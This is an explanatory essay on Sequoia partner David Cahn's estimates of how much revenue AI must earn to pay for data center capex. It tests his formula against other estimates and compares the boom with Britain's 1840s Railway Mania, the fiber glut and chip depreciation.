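# David Cahn on AI spending as an investment bubble, and the comparison with railroads

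## What does Cahn claim, and how does he calculate the missing revenue?

David Cahn is a partner at Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Since September 2023 he has kept a running estimate of how much AI would have to earn to pay for the data centers that companies are building for it. He joined Sequoia early that year, aged 27, from the investment firm Coatue, where his deals included Databricks and Stability AI, according to Axios' *David Cahn leaves Coatue for Sequoia Capital* (2023). He says in his Sequoia Capital profile, *David Cahn*, that he started at Coatue in 2018 and went "all in on AI" once he made partner.

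Cahn argues that spending on data centers has far outpaced the revenue AI brings in, and that many of the investors paying for them will lose money. He also thinks that AI is valuable and that a glut of cheap computing will help the people who build and use it. He is open about his interest in this, since Sequoia funds startups that would buy the cheap computing. On November 30, 2026, with AI stocks falling, he restated both views in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), writing that the spending boom had reached "unsustainable levels" while the fundamentals behind AI "have never been stronger".

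Cahn's calculation is easier to follow if you know who pays whom. Nvidia sells most of the GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run AI models. Its biggest customers are the hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out GPUs, also buy them. What these companies spend on chips and buildings is capital expenditure (capex), which is money spent on assets that last for years. They use some of the computing capacity ("compute") themselves and rent the rest to AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell products to businesses and the public. Those end customers eventually have to pay for everything further up the chain. In *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* (2025), Cahn argued that they don't yet do so, and that the suppliers are funding their own buildout in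 the hope that enough customers will turn up.

### The 2023 sum

Cahn first did this calculation in *AI's $200B Question* (2023), after strong results at Nvidia had set off a rush of AI investment. Based on analysts' forecasts, he expected Nvidia's GPU sales to reach a run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $50 billion by the end of the year. He then assumed that each dollar spent on a GPU requires about one more dollar to run it in a data center, for a total of $100 billion.

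The companies that put the GPUs to use need a profit as well. His examples ranged from Starbucks to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and he gave them all a gross margin of 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the product, so a company with a 50% margin can spend half its revenue on compute. To cover $100 billion of costs it must sell $200 billion. In general:

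required revenue = Nvidia's run rate × 2 × 1 / (1 − gross margin)

Required revenue is the amount end customers must pay, over the life of the equipment, to justify one year of capex. With a margin of one half, the last factor is also 2, so required revenue is four times Nvidia's sales.

Cahn then estimated how much of the $200 billion technology companies would earn from AI. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's revenue was $1 billion a year. Microsoft had said it expected $10 billion from AI products, and Cahn assumed the same for Google, Meta and Apple. He assumed $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. These figures add up to $71 billion and leave $129 billion unaccounted for, which he called a "$125B+ hole". He described the figures as "dummy assumptions", and they were generous, as he intended. Only OpenAI's $1 billion was reported as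 money that customers were already paying.

### From $200 billion to $1.5 trillion

The later essays use the same formula with a different input. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), Cahn kept his assumed revenues, added a few more companies to the list, and found the gap had grown to $500 billion. He gave the whole series in *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). Dividing his later totals by four gives the Nvidia sales they are based on.

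| Date | Nvidia run rate | Data center cost | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Cahn calculates the 2026 figure of $1.5 trillion in two ways. His formula takes the run rate that Nvidia's data center business should reach in the fourth quarter, doubles it to cover everything in a data center besides the chips, and doubles it again for margin. The second method starts with the hyperscalers' data center capex for 2026, which most forecasts put at around $750 billion, and doubles it for margin. The $1.5 trillion is what customers would eventually have to pay for the results of that spending. Cahn also gives a figure of roughly $3 trillion, the total revenue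 required for all the capex since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

The $750 billion figure is roughly right. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at Wharton, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 used company filings and forecasts to arrive at $755 billion for 2026: $200 billion at Amazon, $180 billion at Alphabet (Google's parent), $175 billion at Microsoft, $135 billion at Meta and $65 billion at Oracle. The same five companies spent $381 billion in 2025 and $155 billion in 2022. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but omit xAI and the neoclouds, which added about $38 billion in 2025. The errors are small for a rough calculation, and they at least partly offset each other.

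Cahn expects estimates based on Nvidia's sales to understate AI spending from now on. Those sales don't include custom chips such as Google's TPUs, and memory has become so expensive that Nvidia's chips account for a smaller share of the total cost.

### The same sum in gigawatts

In 2025 AI companies began announcing their plans in gigawatts of electrical power, and Cahn complained that this obscured how much money was involved. Before AI, a very big data center used 50 megawatts, a twentieth of a gigawatt. He converted power to dollars at $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips, and doubled the cost to account for the end user's margin, without adding a margin for the hyperscaler.

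Nvidia had offered to help OpenAI finance a ten-gigawatt data center program, which would thus cost $400 billion and require $800 billion of revenue. People in the industry were using a hundred gigawatts as a base case for construction through 2030, which would cost $4 trillion and require $8 trillion of revenue. Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could justify spending on that scale.

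Cahn's result depends heavily on his assumed cost of $40 billion per gigawatt. He considered this a lower bound, since Nvidia had quoted up to $50–60 billion for its coming Vera Rubin generation of chips. The Wachters instead use $12.5 billion, the middle of a range from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though they note that another economist estimated costs as high as $40 billion. At $12.5 billion, a hundred gigawatts would require $2.5 trillion in revenue, less than a third of Cahn's figure. The higher cost looks more accurate for current hardware. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, put the chips alone at about $30 billion per gigawatt in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

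### Testing the method

Cahn's 2023 calculation doubled Nvidia's sales to account for energy, and this justification was its weakest step. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at the rival firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), responded in a Twitter thread, estimating that electricity costs about 15 cents over five years for each dollar of hardware, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*. By that estimate, Cahn's figure is far too high if the extra dollar really stands for energy.

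Cahn replied to critics of the doubling in a footnote the following year. He wrote that Nvidia had given the same one-half share on page 14 of a presentation to analysts in October 2023, days after his essay. He kept the doubling but changed his reason for it, now describing the other half as energy, buildings, backup generators and so on. A multiplier of two may still be a little high. Patel and Dean put chips at 60–70% of data center capex, which implies a multiplier of 1.4 to 1.7 and would lower the Nvidia route's result to between $1.1 trillion and $1.25 trillion. The capex route avoids the problem because it starts from the hyperscalers' total spending.

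The doubling for margin has changed meaning since 2023. The 50% then belonged only to the end user of the GPU, and Cahn pointed out that any profit for the cloud company would raise the required revenue. In 2026 the same 50% has to cover both the hyperscaler and the AI product company. If the two earned equal margins, each would get about 29%, since 0.71 × 0.71 is roughly one half. If the AI company instead kept its 50% and the hyperscaler also took, say, 30%, the $750 billion of capex would require over $2.1 trillion in revenue. Cahn's latest estimate is therefore based on a more lenient margin assumption than his early ones.

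Patel and Dean set a much lower threshold. With American AI capex at $400 billion a year in 2025, they wrote that the data centers under construction had to bring in $400 billion over their lifetime for AI not to be a bubble in the short term. They did not double the figure to allow for margin. They thought this much revenue was plausible because Google and Meta already earned $400 billion a year from advertising, and a $1,000-a-month AI plan for each of the world's 27 million software engineers would alone bring in $324 billion a year. Applied to 2026, their test requires $750 billion in revenue, while Cahn's requires $1.5 trillion. But a company that takes in exactly what it spent on chips and buildings has nothing left for electricity, staff or a return to its investors, so their threshold makes more sense as a minimum below which losses are certain.

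Appenzeller's main objection was that Cahn looked for the revenue in the wrong place. He noted that companies spend over $200 billion a year on networking equipment, yet nobody looks for a matching $800 billion of "networking software" revenue. Google, for example, uses its network to sell ads, and the income is counted as ad revenue. He expected AI to become part of every product that contains software, so $50 billion of GPU spending would spread easily across the $5 trillion spent worldwide on information technology.

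This is a good point, and it still applies to Meta and Google, which can earn back part of their capex through better-targeted ads without selling AI products. But it is a weaker argument about the total than it was in 2023, because $50 billion was 1% of that $5 trillion and $750 billion is 15% of it. The ad revenue also counts only if Meta and Google would not have earned it without AI.

The Wachters turn the question around. They assume that companies invest sensibly, and ask how much more productive the AI sector must have become for the spending to make sense. In their model the amount of equipment worth owning rises in step with productivity, so if productivity grows by a factor x, companies want x times the equipment. They estimate that the five firms had $620 billion of it before the boom, a quarter of which wears out each year. Over 2024–2027 the firms must replace a year's wear on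 the old stock, expand to the new size, and then make good three years' wear on the larger stock:

total investment = 620 × (0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x)

Actual and projected capex for the four years comes to $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion for 2027. Solving for x gives about 2.7. If productivity rises by less than that, the investment loses value.

The Wachters calculate a larger requirement than Cahn does, partly because only a third of output in their model goes to the owners of the equipment, while Cahn assumes half of revenue can go toward paying for it. By their numbers, the AI sector's annual output has to rise from about $870 billion to $2.34 trillion. The Wachters present this result as what managers must believe, and managers may be wrong, as they were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Each company may also be investing as if it will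 win a market that they can't all win.

### Lifetime revenue and annual revenue

People often mistakenly report Cahn's numbers as annual. Dubach, for example, writes in *AI Capex Arms Race* that Cahn says AI needs $600 billion in "annual revenue". Cahn's figure is for the whole life of the equipment. The lifetime and annual figures are equal, however, once spending has been constant for as long as the equipment lasts. Suppose companies spend $750 billion every year on equipment that lasts four years. Each year's purchase must earn $1.5 trillion over its life, or $375 billion a year. After four years, four generations of equipment are running at once, and together they must earn $1.5 trillion a year.

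That is also why Cahn could subtract yearly revenues from a lifetime requirement in 2023. He described the gap as one for each year of capex "at today's levels", and if the levels hold, the subtraction works. They haven't held. Capex roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026, so most of the equipment is new and the annual requirement is still well below $1.5 trillion. Spreading the $3 trillion running total over four years gives about $750 billion a year. (Four years is the Wachters' assumption. Patel and Dean give GPUs only three, and how fast chips lose value matters a good deal for the comparison with railroads.)

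Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it would bring in $68 billion over a full year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Forlini wrote in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (2026) that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected.

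The two figures can't simply be added because the companies count some sales differently, as Mills explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Counted Anthropic's way, OpenAI's run rate would be about $70 billion. Together, then, the two companies earn between $118 billion and $138 billion a year.

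That is about a third of the $375 billion a year that the 2026 equipment needs, and less than a fifth of the $750 billion for everything since ChatGPT. The true shortfall must be smaller, because other companies sell AI too and much of the 2026 equipment has barely come into use. Growth would also reduce it. If the two companies' combined revenue grew 50% a year from $118 billion, it would total about $1.4 trillion over the next four years, nearly enough for the 2026 equipment if all of it went toward that equipment.

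The gap Cahn calculates has widened in dollars every time, but since 2024 AI revenue has covered a rapidly growing share of the amount he says is needed. In 2023, OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion a year was 0.5% of the required $200 billion. In 2024, its $3.4 billion was about the same share of $600 billion. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $17 billion, or 2% of $840 billion, and they are now at about 8% of $1.5 trillion. Cahn wrote in July that AI coding had given data centers a clearer way to earn back their cost.

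But the required revenue also keeps rising. Anthropic's filing listed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If the five big builders spend the $1,090 billion that the Wachters estimate for 2027, customers would have to spend another $2.2 trillion under Cahn's rule.

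## Does the comparison with railroads hold?

Even if customers never spend that much, somebody may still find a use for the data centers. Cahn made this point in his first essay, in 2023. He wrote that overbuilding in earlier technology cycles had often "incinerated capital" while making new products cheaper to develop, and he expected AI to repeat the pattern. Some critics took the idea further. They told him that spending on GPUs is like building railroads, and that the trains will eventually come, followed by farm exports, malls and amusement parks.

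In June 2024 Cahn replied that he agreed, but that the comparison missed a few points. He argued that railroad owners have pricing power that owners of GPU data centers lack, that investors lost a great deal of money even on railroads, and that chips lose value much faster than track does. His source for the losses was *Engines That Move Markets*, Alasdair Nairn's history of technology investing. Historical evidence supports his points about losses and chips, but railroads had less pricing power than he assumed.

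### Pricing power

Cahn's example was a railroad between San Francisco and Los Angeles. The route has room for only so many tracks, so whoever owns them has close to a monopoly. GPU computing, by contrast, is turning into a commodity that customers rent by the hour, and new companies keep entering the market. He compared it to the airline business. Running a flight is expensive but carrying one more passenger costs very little, so airlines with empty seats keep cutting fares. Similarly, if electricity costs as little relative to the hardware as Appenzeller estimated, an owner with idle chips will rent them out at a very low price rather than switch them off.

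Railroads have the same mix of high fixed costs and low running costs, and companies found it easier to duplicate a route than Cahn's example suggests. The best evidence comes from Britain, which had about 2,000 miles of line before the Railway Mania of the 1840s. Parliament then approved more than 9,700 miles of new line in five years. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, used timetables to reconstruct the network in 1843 and 1850. They deleted one stretch of track at a time and calculated whether passengers could still reach their destinations by rail. In 1843, 67% of the stretches had no substitute. By 1850, only 18% of those same stretches had none, and the typical detour had shrunk from 22% of the journey to 9%.

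Fares fell over the 1840s. The number of passengers grew by 180% but the money they paid grew by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. This was partly because of competition, and probably also partly because an 1844 law required a cheap daily train.

Railroads did keep a monopoly on short trips. For a journey of under ten miles in 1850, the best alternative route was typically about eleven times as long. Railroads also regained some pricing power through mergers, which ended price wars such as the one between the Midland Counties and the Birmingham and Derby railways. If we count only competition from other companies, 66% of the established railroads' routes still had no rival in 1850, down from 85% in 1843.

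But defending those routes was expensive. The established companies built lines mainly to stop rivals from building them, and their profit per mile fell by about a third. Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma because the companies might all have done best by not expanding, but any company that didn't expand while its rivals did would have done worse. Cahn describes the hyperscalers similarly. In his 2025 essay on circular deals, he called the cloud business a "ruthless oligopoly" whose members can't risk waiting to see how AI develops.

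So railroads and GPU data centers differ less than Cahn thought, at least judging by Britain. This doesn't help his critics, because it means railroad owners suffered from the same price competition that he predicts for GPU owners. Unlike a small town's only railroad, a data center also rarely has captive customers, because many of its customers can rent computing elsewhere.

### What investors lost on railroads

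British railroad investment peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko. That was half of all investment in the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts this year's spending on computing by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP. The total capital invested in British railroads rose from £77.5 million in 1844 to £245.8 million in 1850, according to Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Railroad shares fell 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. Dividends fell from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% in 1850.

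The new lines carried real traffic, but they cost more and earned less than promoters had promised. The first three rows below use figures from that paper and from Odlyzko's *The Railway Mania* (2012), and the last row follows from them.

| | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost per mile | £20,000 | £30,000–40,000 |
| Annual revenue per mile | £2,000 | £1,000–1,500 |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 40% | 50% |
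| Annual return on the money invested | 6% | 1.25–2.5% |

Even at the top of the range, the new lines earned less than British government bonds, which were among the safest investments available and paid about 3% at the time. Ordinary shareholders bore most of the losses. People who held railroad bonds or preference shares, which had first claim on the profits, nearly always did well.

The critics were right that the traffic would come. Revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848, but by 1856 it had passed its 1845 level, on a network more than three times as long. Dividends never came close to their old level again. The public kept using the railroads, although the system was not a very good one. The financial historian William Quinn told Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, that building the network through a bubble had left it so badly designed that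 it still causes problems.

Investors don't always lose, however. Britain had an earlier railroad mania in the 1830s, which Odlyzko, in *This time is different* (2010), calls wildly speculative but profitable. It looked unprofitable at first. Costs overran, rising from about £50 million to £75 million, and at the end of 1841 a railroad newspaper complained that almost any other investment would have paid better. Two years later dividends had risen and opinion had turned. This success misled investors in the 1840s. When their shares began to fall, many assumed that prices would recover as they had before, and they kept paying for construction. A few bad years for AI investors would therefore not prove Cahn right, and a recovery from one slump would be poor evidence that they would recover from the next slump.

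Odlyzko himself is unimpressed by comparisons between railroads and AI. He told Harford that people at least understood how railroads worked and what they were for. Similarly, in August 2026 Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called AI the biggest scientific bet that civilization has ever made, whereas with railroads "the only question was the business case", according to Lightsource's *berkeley agentic ai summit 2026 takeaways* (2026). If Sekhon is right, the 1840s should worry AI investors more, because the business case for railroads failed even though engineers already knew how to build them.

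### Unused fiber

Between 1996 and 2002, American telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance networks at roughly $100 billion. The companies were building for internet traffic that the carrier WorldCom said was doubling every 100 days, or growing about twelvefold a year. Traffic was actually only doubling each year. Dubach writes that just 5% of the installed capacity was in use by 2001, and that filling the rest took a decade, during which there were several dozen bankruptcies.

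Investors who are optimistic about AI reply that GPUs don't sit idle like this. In August 2026 Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said that much of the fiber laid in the internet boom was speculative, whereas buyers have now paid for or reserved nearly every GPU before it is made. According to Dong Jing's article *顶尖风投a16z* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Casado also said that suppliers of key components had sold their output into 2028, that an auction for a few thousand GPUs could last several days, and that resellers were charging four times the original price. His colleague Ben Horowitz added that in the late 1990s there weren't enough people online to use the bandwidth. The firm was launching a fund for AI infrastructure at the time, so it had a reason to talk up demand, but resellers couldn't get four times the original price if there were a glut of GPUs.

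This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks today's GPUs are sitting unused as the fiber did, but a weaker one to Cahn. The buyers Casado had in mind include the hyperscalers, and Cahn doesn't dispute that they want chips. He asks whether the customers at the end of the chain will pay enough to cover the hyperscalers' costs, and an advance order from Microsoft or Amazon doesn't show whether they will.

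The Railway Mania also shows that heavy use doesn't guarantee a profit. DSHR's Blog (2026) carries the same argument about old chips, using airlines as an example. An airline may keep an aging plane for the Thanksgiving rush, but the plane earns little and isn't worth much.

### How long chips stay useful

Cahn wrote that in a technology boom it is hard to pick the winners but easier to pick the losers, and gave the canals as an example from the railroad age. The canals lost to a better technology, not through overbuilding, so they are a poor comparison for railroad shareholders and a better one for old GPUs.

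Better chips reduce the value of old ones, and nothing comparable happens to railroad track. In 2024 Cahn expected Nvidia's coming B100 chip to perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 for 25% more money, which is twice the performance per dollar. Once buyers can get as many of the new chips as they want, an old one is worth at most half its original price, and less if it also uses more electricity for the same work. A second improvement of that size would lower the limit to a quarter, and Nvidia now releases a new generation every year instead of every two.

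How quickly chips lose value also affects the profits that companies report. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over its expected life as a yearly charge called depreciation. If half of 2026's $750 billion in capex goes on chips, the charge is $62.5 billion a year over six years, or $125 billion a year over three. The companies have spent the same cash either way, but their profits look much better in the early years with the longer life.

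Dubach reports that the hyperscalers had lengthened the assumed life of their servers from four years to five or six, and that Amazon later partly reversed this change. In late 2024, Amazon took a $920 million charge to retire some equipment early. From January 2025, it cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and expected this to lower that year's operating income by $700 million. Michael Burry, an investor known for foreseeing the American mortgage crisis, estimates that the hyperscalers will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

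Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has joked that once the company's Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation, which includes the H100. He had an interest in promoting Blackwells, and his prediction has not held up, because people will pay for old chips as long as new ones are scarce. Raghu Raghuram, a former head of the software company VMware, said in the same conversation as Casado that GPU prices had fallen as usual and then come back up, which he found almost unprecedented.

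So far the shortage has worked against Cahn's prediction, but he was predicting the value of H100s three or four years after 2024, and that time isn't up. The shortage also makes it hard to tell how long a chip would stay valuable in a normal market. DSHR's Blog argues that the extra value of older hardware will vanish once supply catches up. Cahn also wrote in November 2026 that much of the market's euphoria had come from "gimmicks like price increases and bottlenecks".

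### What would outlast a crash

Cahn's rule that chips make up half the cost of a data center allows a rough estimate of what investors would have left. Half of the $750 billion for 2026, or $375 billion, would go to chips. If chips last four years and everything else lasts twenty, losing value evenly, then after five years the chips would be worth nothing and the other $375 billion would have shrunk to about $280 billion, or 37% of the original $750 billion. If chips are 60–70% of the cost, as Patel and Dean think, only $170–225 billion would remain. These numbers are an illustration, and the twenty-year lifespan is a guess.

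They may also be too generous. Cahn's second half originally included energy, and nobody can resell electricity that a data center has already used. Memory now accounts for more of the cost, and becomes outdated much as the chips do. Even the buildings may not hold their value. Horowitz expects the next generation of computing to make most existing data centers obsolete. A rack of servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts and is heading for 100 to 150, which requires liquid cooling, higher voltages and stronger floors. A building designed for AI in 2026 should do better than an older one, but could also become obsolete a few generations later.

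Power supply is the part of the AI build-out most likely to last. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, who also compares the AI boom to the railroads, thinks it would be the most durable legacy of a crash, as Long Yue reports in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*, also on Wallstreetcn. He said that a world left with a lot of spare electricity would be a good one. It would be good for whoever uses the electricity next, but power is a small part of what investors are paying for. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing AI with the telecom boom, says that the expensive hardware makes up a larger share of the cost than it did with fiber and doesn't last as long.

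Cahn's 2025 essay on circular deals added a more hopeful precedent. When smartphones arrived, investors paid for huge ride and food delivery fleets before there was enough demand for them, and the investment eventually paid off. He contrasted this with railroads and telecom, which were so overbuilt that the investment can take a very long time to pay off, "if it ever does". This contrast is a little unfair, because the railroads of the 1830s did pay off.

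The comparison depends on how long AI equipment stays useful. Demand took about a decade to catch up with Britain's railroad network of the 1840s, and about as long to fill America's fiber. A GPU bought in 2026 may be useful for perhaps three to six years. If the paying customers don't arrive until 2036, they may well use the same power lines and some of the same buildings, but the chips will need to be replaced.

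## Who loses and who gains if too much is built?

A company that knows its chips will soon be out of date has a good reason to build slowly. In Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* (2024), Cahn asked readers to imagine that they controlled the world's only AI company and knew that AI would matter as much as the internet. He thought they would take their time, waiting for some revenue, seeing how liquid cooling performed, and putting power plants and data centers in the right places. They wouldn't commit to several years of spending at once, because new models and chips might need a different kind of building.

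### Why companies build too much anyway

Cahn attributes the rush to competition between Microsoft, Amazon and Google. When Microsoft spends more, Amazon has to follow or risk losing cloud customers, which gives Microsoft a reason to spend more again. Land, power and labor are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival. Each increase is also easy to justify because the three companies were worth over $7 trillion and could afford it.

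As with Britain's railroads, building heavily can be sensible for each company even if it is wasteful overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building too much would cost a cloud company $50 billion in write-offs, while building too little would lose it $500 billion of business. The company should build if it thinks the chance of high demand is above about 9%, because 9% of $500 billion roughly equals 91% of $50 billion. If three companies reason this way about the same customers, they could build up to three times what those customers need.

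Cahn also suspected that companies spend heavily on AI infrastructure partly to keep competitors out, since only those that can survive big write-offs can afford to compete. From that point of view, he wrote, "overbuilding may be perfectly rational".

But even the richest companies have limits on what they can spend. In July 2026 Alphabet reported negative free cash flow for the first time, according to the software industry site SaaStr, meaning its capex exceeded the cash its business brought in. The companies also hadn't always raised their spending automatically. In early 2025 Microsoft walked away from two data center leases, and investors thought Amazon was buying too few GPUs for its size. Cahn took both as signs that the companies wanted somebody else to carry more of the risk.

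### Who carries the demand risk

Demand risk is the risk that paying customers don't arrive for capacity already built. Cahn, in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, also from 2024, went through the supply chain and found that nearly everyone was passing this risk to the hyperscalers:

- TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, has an incentive to build slightly too few factories. Nvidia can't easily go elsewhere.
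- Makers of generators and cooling systems doubted that the orders would last, so the cloud companies promised to buy years of output in advance.
- Property developers started construction only after a technology company had signed a lease of 15 or 20 years, long enough to repay the whole investment.
- Lenders financed GPU purchases, but mostly with rental guarantees from the big technology companies. Many of them thought of the loans as lending to those companies.

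The hyperscalers also bought GPUs early, though they could have put up empty buildings and added chips as customers came. They were the largest source of money for the AI labs. The end customer carries no demand risk and can switch to another AI model or stop paying.

In 2025 some of the risk moved to Oracle and CoreWeave, which took on business that the much larger Microsoft and Amazon had left. Chip makers then made what people call circular deals, in which a supplier finances a customer that buys the supplier's products. Cahn listed four arrangements in October 2025. Nvidia would invest in OpenAI, AMD would give OpenAI the right to up to 10% of its shares, and Broadcom would build ten gigawatts of capacity with OpenAI. Nvidia had also agreed to back up demand for CoreWeave's capacity if revenue fell short.

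In the Sequoia podcast episode *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, a chip analyst, argues that Nvidia's Jensen Huang is bankrolling smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, to create a "multipolar world". Without them, Nvidia would depend more on the hyperscalers, which are all developing chips to compete with it.

### Nvidia's offer to OpenAI

Nvidia said it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt of new data centers, up to ten gigawatts. At Cahn's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, $20 billion would go to chips. If Nvidia supplied all of them, it would invest $10 billion in OpenAI and receive $20 billion in sales. This is like selling the chips for half cash and half OpenAI shares. If chips cost $30 billion per gigawatt, as Patel and Dean estimate, the shares would cover a third of the price.

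Somebody else has to provide the remaining $30 billion, or $300 billion for all ten gigawatts. If the end customers never came, Nvidia would still have been paid for its chips, but it would hold OpenAI shares worth less than it paid for them and would sell fewer chips in the future. The people who provided the $30 billion would own much of a data center full of aging GPUs. Nvidia would therefore take on some of the demand risk, but less than the size of the deal suggests. Its sales would also overstate demand, since half the money for the chips came from Nvidia itself.

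Cahn wrote that the deals seemed more like statements of intent than firm commitments, and Tom Wig of Morgan Stanley called the ten gigawatts "aspirational". Their caution was justified, because in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round, instead of following the $100 billion plan.

### How cheap computing is supposed to help

Cahn divides AI companies into producers of compute, which build and rent out capacity, and consumers of compute, which use it to make something else. He discussed this in October 2025 on a venture capital podcast, 20VC's *Sequoia Partner, David Cahn* (2025). According to an automated summary of the conversation, Video Highlight's *Sequoia Partner, David Cahn on Who Wins in AI, Defence*, he argued that if producers build too much, they have to cut their prices. Consumers of compute then pay less for it, so their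 gross margins rise. Most investors were nevertheless backing the producers, who by his estimate received over 80% of the money.

The table shows how this might work for a startup that spends half its revenue on compute, if the price of compute falls by 40%. The numbers are illustrative.

| Per sale | Before the glut | Startup keeps its price | Rivals force its price down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the customer | $100 | $100 | $67 |
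| Compute | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| Other direct costs | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Gross profit | $40 | $60 | $27 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 60% | 40% |

In the last column, the customer gets the whole benefit, and the startup has to make about 50% more sales to earn the same gross profit. Cahn's argument that GPU owners will compete away their profits also applies to startups with similar products, because their rivals can rent the same cheap GPUs. Customers are therefore more certain to benefit than startups. A startup keeps the benefit only if it sells something others can't easily copy.

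### What happened to prices

Lower AI prices don't have to come from overbuilding. Roughly speaking:

cost of a task = rental price of a GPU-hour × GPU-hours needed

A glut lowers the hourly price of renting chips, and Cahn's prediction about overbuilding concerns this price. Better software and better chips reduce the number of hours needed, although a better chip may cost more per hour.

In June 2024 the evidence supported Cahn, who reported that the GPU shortage of late 2023 had almost disappeared. By 2026 the shortage was back, and GPU prices had recovered. In October Horowitz said on a podcast that the price of tokens (the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for) was falling but the price of GPUs was not. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had just told Horowitz not to expect normal supply before the end of 2028, according to Bao Yilong's *AI泡沫破了吗？* on Wallstreetcn.

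AI can still get cheaper. In *How GPU Prices Can Double While AI Gets Cheaper*, the venture capitalist Tunguz cites Berkeley research in which a better harness, the software that manages a model's work, cut the cost of the same result by 71%. If GPU prices doubled and the whole cost doubled with them, the result would still be 42% cheaper than before (2 × 0.29 = 0.58 of the original cost). Tunguz adds that two startups selling this result at the same price could have gross margins of 38% and 75%, a bigger difference than the glut makes in the table above.

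Competition between AI labs also pushes prices down. SaaStr reports that Anthropic halved its price when it released its Opus 5 model in July 2026. Tunguz's *How Large is the AI Circle?* reports costs between $1.99 and $7.63 per task for three leading models with the same score on an index of ability. Some low prices may be subsidized, however. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) argues that AI companies had been selling below cost to inflate demand and could no longer afford to. Subsidized prices depend on investors and would rise if the investors left.

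High memory prices affect even people who never use AI. At an industry conference in August, a leading memory maker said its existing orders would take three years of production to fill, according to Dong Jing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that entry-level 5G phones in India cost about 30% more than in the previous October, and that Sony had raised the price of the PlayStation 5 by up to $150. Working memory already makes up nearly half of the hardware cost of ordinary servers, according to Contrary Research.

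In 2026 the building boom was making hardware more expensive, and startups were saving money mainly because technology had improved and the labs were competing on price. Cahn may still be right about what happens after a glut, but there hasn't been one since the shortage returned. The next glut could appear first in memory chips. Fortune reports that memory manufacturers have always responded to high prices by all adding capacity at the same time, after which prices crash, and that their new factories should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028.

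### The market fall of autumn 2026

Investors began to lose money before any glut appeared. By the end of September, investors' nervousness had already delayed several medium-sized share offerings, according to The Information's *Wall Street and Silicon Valley Split Over AI’s Price Tag*. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, still reached a record on October 6. On November 5, the Nasdaq 100 was down 5.9% during the day and chip stocks were down as much as 11.2%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4% on November 25, The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported. Chip stocks lost over 10% in both October and November, their first two consecutive monthly losses of that size since 2008, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a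 Second Straight Month* (2026).

Cahn blamed the fall on investors realizing that capex was unsustainable, but that was one of several causes. Interest rates had risen, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made investors worry that politicians would hold up construction. UBS analysts told clients that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity expected in the US in 2028. This is almost the opposite of Cahn's concern, which is that too much will be built.

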